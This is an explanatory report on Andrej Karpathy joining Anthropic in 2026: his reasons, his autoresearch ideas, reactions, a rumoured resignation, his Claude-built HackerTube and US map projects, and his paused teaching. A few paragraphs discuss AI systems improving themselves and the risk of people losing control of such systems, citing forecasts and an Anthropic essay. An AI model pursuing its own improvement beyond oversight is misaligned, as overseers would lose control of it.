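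Karpathy's main argument for working inside a lab was that outsiders lose touch. The labs are secretive, and their staff work on systems that the public will only get later. Without access to that work, he said, his judgment would "start to drift", and he would no longer understand how the newest models worked. He said this made him nervous. Earlier in the conversation, he had told Guo that he wanted to be at the forefront of using agents and felt "extremely nervous" when he wasn't.

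He preferred to go back and forth between working at a lab and working outside one. He would be glad to join a lab "for some amount of time", if one would have him, and then perhaps leave again. Guo joked that Karpathy was looking for a job. Two months later he joined Anthropic, and a commenter on Hacker News pointed to this part of the interview as soon as the news broke.

The interview is strong evidence about his motives because, as far as anyone outside knows, he gave it before he had an Anthropic job to defend. He might already have been in talks with the company, though, in which case he was partly preparing his audience. He also argued longer for staying out than for going in, and there is no good reason to think he had stopped believing that argument by May. He seems to have accepted the drawbacks of going in, possibly for a limited period, which would fit his promise to return to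 education.

### Computing power

Karpathy had run his experiments on a rented machine with eight GPUs. He told Guo that the labs had clusters with tens of thousands. He also said that computing power was hard to get even for people with money. He wanted agents to run as many experiments as possible, so the labs' computing power was an obvious reason to join one, although he didn't give it as his reason.

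He had been considering another way to get computing power. Volunteers have long lent their computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold, and Karpathy thought they could do the same for autoresearch. He reasoned that improvements are hard to find but easy to check. If a volunteer's agents try 10,000 changes and one works, the organisers only have to test that one. False claims from volunteers would do little harm because they would fail the test.

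He thought such a swarm might even "run circles around" the frontier labs, because the rest of the world has far more computers. But the organisers would have to run code written by strangers, which is a serious security risk, and he admitted that he hadn't found a design he was happy with. Another difficulty, which he didn't discuss, is that large training runs need thousands of GPUs that exchange data constantly over very fast connections, and scattered home computers don't have such connections. Volunteers could therefore help most with small models, and a lab would still have the advantage in testing whether an idea works on a big one.

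Karpathy considered that kind of work the most interesting project available, and said the labs were probably already doing it. He wanted researchers to put their ideas into a shared queue, along with ideas an AI had drawn from published papers, and let automated workers test them. He said people "shouldn't be touching any of this" because they have too much confidence in their own judgment, and he included himself because of what the agent had found in nanochat. Two months later he took a job in which he could pursue the same general goal, though his team may not use this design.

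### At the mercy of the labs

On 20 April, a month before the announcement, Karpathy appeared at an event for AI founders and researchers in San Francisco, which the venture capital firm Sequoia describes in *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). The write-up he published ten days later, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), doesn't mention him joining a lab. An LLM had cleaned up the transcript, and he had read it through.

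Karpathy described how much outsiders depend on the labs' choices. He said GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a large amount of chess to the pretraining data. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign of greater general intelligence. He said users are "slightly at the mercy of what the labs do" because they receive a model without a manual and have to discover by trial and error what it does well.

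He had run into this himself with microGPT, a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a very small GPT. He kept asking LLMs to simplify the code for training a language model as far as possible, and they couldn't. He saw no fundamental obstacle and said the labs "just haven't done it yet". Someone on a pretraining team can help fix gaps like these in a way that an independent researcher mostly can't. Karpathy didn't draw that conclusion himself, but it plausibly helped attract him to this particular team.

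microGPT may also help explain why he was willing to put teaching aside. He told Guo that a year earlier he would have made a video about it. Now he thought anyone could ask an agent to explain the code, as slowly and as many times as they liked. His own contribution was the 200 lines, which an agent couldn't have written, and he said the explaining was no longer his domain. He advised people to be strategic and spend their time on what agents can't do. If he took his own advice, making more lectures would have seemed less urgent than it had in 2024. This is an inference, and his announcement gives no hint that he valued education any less.

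In October 2025 he had told Patel that much of the labs' work would probably happen without him. The job at Anthropic at least partly answers that objection, because he had since become the best-known person working on this problem.

### What others inferred

Alberto argues that Karpathy chose relevance over independence "because he's seen what's coming". Alberto links the move to a forecast that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published on 4 May. Clark put the chance at over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. If Karpathy expected something similar, he would have had a strong reason not to wait, because "the next few years" would be the last in which human researchers had much to contribute. But he gave no such forecast in his post, and by "formative" he may have meant something much milder.

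Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) similarly concludes that he wanted to be at the forefront of the age of AI agents, which fits his remarks to Guo about feeling nervous when he wasn't. Caixin also notes that he announced the move one day after the jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI, in the trial where Karpathy's move to Tesla had come up. The magazine treats the timing as a coincidence, and nothing suggests otherwise.

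Commentators had less evidence to explain why he chose Anthropic. The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* calls his choice a clear loss for OpenAI, but doesn't report that OpenAI had offered him a job. Gizmodo describes the move as part of a "Cold War" between the two companies. Fortune's headline says he "defects", though he had left OpenAI more than two years earlier.

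His liking for Anthropic's products is better documented. He had praised Claude Code in December, and in March he told Guo that it felt like a teammate. He thought Claude responded more warmly to his good ideas than to his half-formed ones, and he found himself trying to earn its praise, which he called "really weird". But he also used OpenAI's Codex, and people don't usually choose an employer because they like its chatbot.

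Anthropic was also seeking more money and gaining computing power, both of which would make any lab more attractive to a researcher. According to Quartz, it was discussing a $30 billion investment at a $900 billion valuation, above OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. It had also recently agreed to use Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Musk's SpaceX, the Miami Herald reports. Karpathy would also have found former colleagues there, since former OpenAI researchers had founded Anthropic in 2021. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had worked there for about six months from 2024.

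The most convincing explanation is that Anthropic offered him the job he wanted. It asked him to build a new team to work on the problem he had spent the spring on. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Google would have offered him something similar.

### Reactions

Many reports treated the hire as a win in the competition for a few top researchers. Axios called it "a major coup" and a sign that Anthropic was attracting some of the industry's most respected people. Ross Nordeen, a founding member of Musk's AI company xAI, joined at about the same time. PYMNTS's *Andrej Karpathy Lands at Anthropic Amid AI Research Arms Race* adds that Karpathy is popular with the programmers who buy coding agents, so Anthropic gained influence over its customers as well as research ability. According to one Hacker News user, Karpathy had 2.5 million followers on X and Anthropic had 1.3 million.

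The Miami Herald told investors that Anthropic was betting on AI-assisted research and not purely on computing power. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 suggests that it was pursuing both. AI-assisted research also needs computing power, because agents that propose more experiments need more GPUs to run them.

In the Hacker News discussion *I've joined Anthropic* (posted by dmarcos), one user called Karpathy a great educator and hoped he would keep teaching on the side, but expected confidentiality agreements to make that difficult. Karpathy himself had made a similar point about the labs. A lecturer who knows how Claude's pretraining works can't easily teach pretraining without revealing confidential information or leaving out the best parts.

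Another user wrote more harshly that Karpathy was no longer the person who had written the free tutorials because "he is selling stuff now". Others replied that he had still been posting long free videos recently, and that Tesla had already put him on stage to impress customers and recruits. They were right that he had promoted an employer before, but that hardly refutes the complaint. Karpathy has worked for the company that sells Claude since May 2026, so readers have reason to discount his praise for it from then on.

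A third group worried about what would happen if he succeeded. Alberto describes the job as preparing Claude to improve itself. If each version of Claude makes the next training run 5% to 10% more efficient, he argues, the gains will compound. Efficiency would double in just over seven generations at a steady 10%, and in about 14 at 5%. Steady gains would be valuable but not explosive. The alarming possibility is that each version would be a better researcher than the last, so the percentage would keep rising.

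Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement could bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare, but might also raise the risk of people losing control of AI, and that securing and monitoring such systems would then matter much more. Neither Joseph's post nor Karpathy's describes full self-improvement. "Accelerate" could cover anything from faster tokenizers to agents that run most of the research, and a team could do a lot of useful work at the modest end of that range.

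Some Hacker News users repeated the objection that autoresearch was mostly automatic tuning. One replied that even an inefficient method would probably beat the best human team if it had $100 million of computing power. Another said the proper question was how much computing power the best team would need to match it. That is the right comparison, and a lab can make it only by giving both approaches the same budget.

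Karpathy had voiced misgivings about automating AI research before he joined Anthropic, one of the leading companies, to help do it. He told Guo that he used to go around OpenAI reminding people that if they succeeded, they would all be out of a job. He said that researchers at the labs were automating themselves away, which he found "unnerving". He also wanted more companies at the frontier, so that two or three people wouldn't make the biggest decisions behind closed doors.

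## What has he done since May 2026, and what has become of his plan to teach?

Karpathy was still at Anthropic in late November 2026, six months after he joined. Press coverage up to then mentions no paper, talk or result from the team that Anthropic hired him to build. He has said a lot publicly about how he uses Claude for his own projects, but very little about his job. He still plans to return to teaching but hasn't said when, or what would have to happen first.

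### Praise for Claude, and a quarrel on X

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, three weeks after Karpathy started. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted the same day, Karpathy listed things people could now simply ask for, such as dashboards, single-use apps, or a test suite ten times as large. He expected the Jevons paradox to apply, and said his own demand for software was "growing substantially". The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, if the price of a small program falls to a tenth and people want 16 times as many, they spend 60% more on software. Karpathy's projects that autumn fit the prediction, but Anthropic sells access to Claude and so has a commercial interest in the prediction being true.

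Two weeks later his praise for another product caused a row. On 23 June Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts Claude into the workplace chat program Slack. People mention Claude in a channel as they would a colleague. It then reads the conversation, splits up the task and uses other software to do it. Karpathy called this the third major redesign of how people use LLMs, after the chat window and personal agents like Claude Code.

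Many of his followers thought a chatbot in Slack didn't deserve that description. *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, collects their complaints. Some said he had turned from an educator into a "company man". The harshest said he used to teach people to build from scratch and was now asking them to trust a vendor blindly, since Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights or training data.

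Karpathy then complained that X had "never been this toxic and Reddit-like" in his nearly two decades on the site. He thought the recommendation algorithm encouraged this and that people "get RL'd by it", meaning they learn from likes as a model learns from rewards. If angry posts get the most attention, people write more of them. He gave this as the main reason he was visiting and posting less.

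Musk, who owns X, replied, "We need a complete overhaul of the algorithm." His reply concerned only the feed, although Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk backs Andrej Karpathy amid Claude AI debate*, presents it as support for Karpathy in the argument about Claude. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, also addressed only the feed. According to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026), Bier conceded that X now shows fewer posts from friends of friends and said he would pass the feedback on. Karpathy later deleted his post.

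The critics had a point about Claude Tag. Karpathy himself had said in March that people inside a lab feel pressure to say what the organisation would like them to say, and readers can't tell how much that pressure influenced his favourable post about a new product. He wasn't hiding anything, though, as his job was widely known, and he had praised Claude Code five months before Anthropic hired him. His list of three stages reasonably describes where people have used LLMs. Whether the third matters as much as the first two depends on how many teams come to rely on it, which nobody could know in launch week.

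The "blind trust" complaint is weaker. He had recommended closed products for years, for example in *How I use LLMs*, and his teaching code remained public.

### The resignation that didn't happen

On 26 July, X users noticed that Karpathy's profile didn't mention Anthropic and contained one line about liking to train large neural networks. Some concluded that he had resigned after 68 days. One user claimed that he had handed in his notice a few hours earlier and politely thanked the company, and others said his work email had stopped working. Nobody confirmed either claim.

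Two days earlier Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had posted an open letter supporting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed it at first, and OpenAI and Google joined later, but Anthropic did not. Because of the timing, and because Karpathy is known for open-source code, people joked that his motive was shame about his employer.

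He denied the rumour the same day, calling it strange misinformation and saying he hadn't left. When someone teased him that he couldn't even edit his profile in peace, he joked that people announce resignations with the ten-paragraph essay they have just shared with their team, according to 杨 (2026), in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*. Anthropic had not commented when 于 (2026) reported the denial in *社交媒体删除Anthropic工作简介引发离职猜测，卡帕西回应*.

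The profile was poor evidence even before he answered. It also left out Tesla, OpenAI and Stanford. A copy saved on 9 June already has the short text, so he had probably shortened it at least six weeks before the rumour, and the open letter can't have been the reason. He could have restored the longer version and cut it again in July, but nothing suggests that he did.

When he joined Anthropic, one user predicted that he would leave within six months. That period ended on 19 November. Three days later, La Nación still described him as working there in a profile, *Del Rubik al cerebro ampliado con la IA*, as did Mint at the end of the month.

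### Who sees the frontier

In October Karpathy posted an estimate of how many people have experienced each level of AI. He called it a funnel:

| People | Share of 8 billion | Experience of AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 billion | 75% | Have barely used an LLM |
| 1 to 2 billion | 12.5–25% | Occasionally use free chatbots to search or write |
| About 20 million | 0.25% | Use the best available models professionally, mainly for programming and maths |
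| About 5,000 | 0.00006% | Have access to the strongest models inside the labs |

He meant this to explain why people disagree so much about AI. Someone who uses a free chatbot to tidy emails and someone whose agent has just rebuilt a whole application are both describing what they have seen. He said he understood why his non-technical friends found AI little help in their work. The third group had formed very recently. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology news site, quotes him as saying he was still typing code by hand less than a year earlier.

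Only the top half of the funnel can be checked against other figures. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) compares it with a Microsoft report, which found that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Roughly 5.3 billion people are that age, so about a billion used it, which is the low end of Karpathy's range. Microsoft's highest national figure is 73.3%, in the United Arab Emirates, and the average across the global South is 16.2%. The 20 million and the 5,000 are Karpathy's own rough guesses.

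He described the smallest group as working with thousands of agents that can spend weeks on one large project. Tasks that might have taken leading specialists years now took weeks, but people can't read the results as fast as agents produce them. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes his examples. One was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which people were still piecing together many months later. Another was a set of 722 manuscripts on frontier mathematics. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years to check them all.

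In March, as an outsider, he had worried that his judgment would drift without access to the labs' newest systems. By October he was presumably one of the 5,000, and he was telling everyone else that they couldn't see what he saw. He may well be right, but his readers can't verify the strongest part of the claim.

### HackerTube

Late in the evening on Friday 30 October, Karpathy went to YouTube and found what he called "an enshittified wall of slop". The next morning he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to build a replacement from videos recommended on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. About two hours later he had a working website, hackertube.org.

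Karpathy (2026), in *HackerTube*, describes how it was done:

1. Claude downloaded all of Hacker News's comments, about 43 million according to thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.
2. It filtered them and had Sonnet, another Claude model, go through what remained.
3. After removing spam it had about 40,000 comments that recommended a YouTube video, or roughly one in every thousand.
4. It kept 6,454 videos that at least a few people had recommended, and sorted them into 150 topics.
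5. It built a site that looks like YouTube, put it on a rented server and secured it.

Visitors don't need an account because the site bases its recommendations on history stored in their browsers. Each thumbnail is a frame from the middle of the video, so uploaders can't use an exaggerated picture to attract clicks.

The only things Karpathy did by hand were getting a key from Google that let the program look up details of the videos, starting the server, and buying the domain name. He wrote that he no longer reads code, writes it or types commands: "I only talk to Claude and have it do everything."

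That goes further than the "agentic engineering" he recommended in February, in which a person directs the agents and checks their work. He told Claude to "secure, harden and optimize" the site, and he says he didn't read the code to check that it had. This is close to his original definition of vibe coding. The risk is small because visitors don't give the site passwords or personal details, but it would be reckless to build banking software this way.

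Business Today reports that people praised the speed and the idea, though some found the videos dated. The selection method is probably the reason, since a video from 2012 has had 14 years to collect several recommendations and one from last month has had only a few weeks. Claude could correct for this by counting recommendations per year, but someone first has to notice the problem and decide that newer videos matter.

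### A map with 45,000 lines of code

On 26 November Karpathy posted a larger project, an interactive map of the United States in the style of *Civilization*, a strategy game in which players develop cities on a grid of hexagons. To build it, Claude Opus 5.5 had downloaded data from 31 public sources, including the Census Bureau and the Geological Survey, and written about 45,000 lines of code in seven hours.

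The map divides the country into hexagons about 25 kilometres across. Economic output appears as "gold", San Jose has a "Campus", and Detroit is "Motor City". Users can switch between 19 views, such as income or natural disasters, and look up more than 3,100 counties, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code*. Karpathy said he didn't know exactly where he was going with it but found it fun to browse. He suggested that someone else could turn it into a game, since he had only half of his weekly Claude allowance left.

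Claude wrote about 107 lines a minute for seven hours, and the result is more than five times as long as the first version of nanochat. Someone who read 500 lines an hour would need 90 hours to get through it, so a person could have checked very little of it. The number of lines is a poor measure of the achievement, since Karpathy had complained in January that agents might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

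Some mistakes are obvious without reading any code. Claude left out a few states and territories, and Karpathy said so. Others would be much harder to spot, because the sources use different areas and the program has to fit them all onto the same hexagons. A common way to do this is to divide a county's total by area:

$$y_h = \sum_c Y_c \, \frac{\text{area}(h \cap c)}{\text{area}(c)}$$

Here $Y_c$ is the total for county *c*, such as its economic output, and $y_h$ is the amount assigned to hexagon *h*. Suppose a county of 2,000 square kilometres produces $10 billion a year, and a hexagon covers 500 of those square kilometres. The formula assigns the hexagon $2.5 billion, even if that area is desert and all the businesses are in a town at the other end of the county. The totals would still add up and the map would look convincing. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently assessed the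 map's accuracy.

Both projects support what Karpathy had been saying about agents since December 2025. One person with an idea can now get a working program in a morning or a day, including the tedious parts such as collecting data and setting up a server. The projects were easy cases, though, because they were new and self-contained, and mistakes in them would do little harm.

### No results from the research team yet

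HackerTube and the map reveal little about Karpathy's job. He made them with Opus 5.5, which ordinary customers can use, whereas his October post was about much stronger systems inside the labs. Testing an idea in pretraining research is also slower and more expensive than testing a website, because the change has to work on large models too.

La Nación wrote on 22 November that he "will" put together a team to speed up pretraining research. It was probably repeating the announcement from May, so the wording isn't good evidence that the team doesn't exist yet. The newspaper also calls him an Anthropic executive, though he joined as a member of the technical staff. The lack of published results is not a sign of failure, because he had to recruit people first, and a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason to keep it from competitors.

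Anthropic wrote in its amended share filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to thezvi. But Anthropic doesn't mention Karpathy's team in the passage thezvi quotes.

### The plan to teach

His only public commitment to return to education is still the line in his May announcement, which Daring Fireball (2026) reproduces, that he planned to resume his work on it "in time". The Decoder paraphrased this as a plan to resume when the time is right, which suggests he is waiting for something in particular, but he named no date or condition. He had told Guo in March that he might go in and out of the labs, so a return in a few years would be in character, though anything beyond that would be a guess.

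He also hasn't announced what will happen to Eureka Labs. devtake's *Karpathy joins Anthropic pretraining* describes the company as paused and says it had posted no public update since late 2025. The article isn't very reliable, since it says he joined Anthropic 14 months after leaving OpenAI, when the gap was 27 months. But its account is consistent with the abandoned page for LLM101n, and later coverage mentions no relaunch, sale or closure.

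Karpathy's own website can mislead on this point because it is out of date. In mid-November its newest entry was still dated "2024 -" and described him in the present tense as creating educational videos on AI. The latest lectures it lists are the two from February 2025, and it mentions neither Eureka Labs nor Anthropic. It refers readers to X and GitHub for his latest work, but in June he said he was posting less on X. Reports on his work since May don't mention any new lecture.

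Much of what he publishes now is meant for other people's agents. In April, before he joined Anthropic, he described a way to have an LLM keep a personal encyclopedia. The user puts research material into a folder, and the model reads it, writes a set of linked pages and keeps them up to date. He shared this as a file of ideas on GitHub. La Nación reports that it led to hundreds of variants and that Google based an open standard on it. People can also download HackerTube's data and give it to an agent to make their own version.

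This fits his remark in March that explaining code was no longer his domain because agents could do it. But someone who asks an agent to copy HackerTube gets a website without having to learn how it works, whereas LLM101n's students were supposed to write everything themselves so that they would understand it.

His October figures also strengthen the case for teaching. In 2025 he said he was working on education because he worried about people being left behind, and he now says the gap in understanding is growing. An agent can explain a transformer very patiently, but only to people who think to ask, and he estimates that about six billion people have barely used one of these models.
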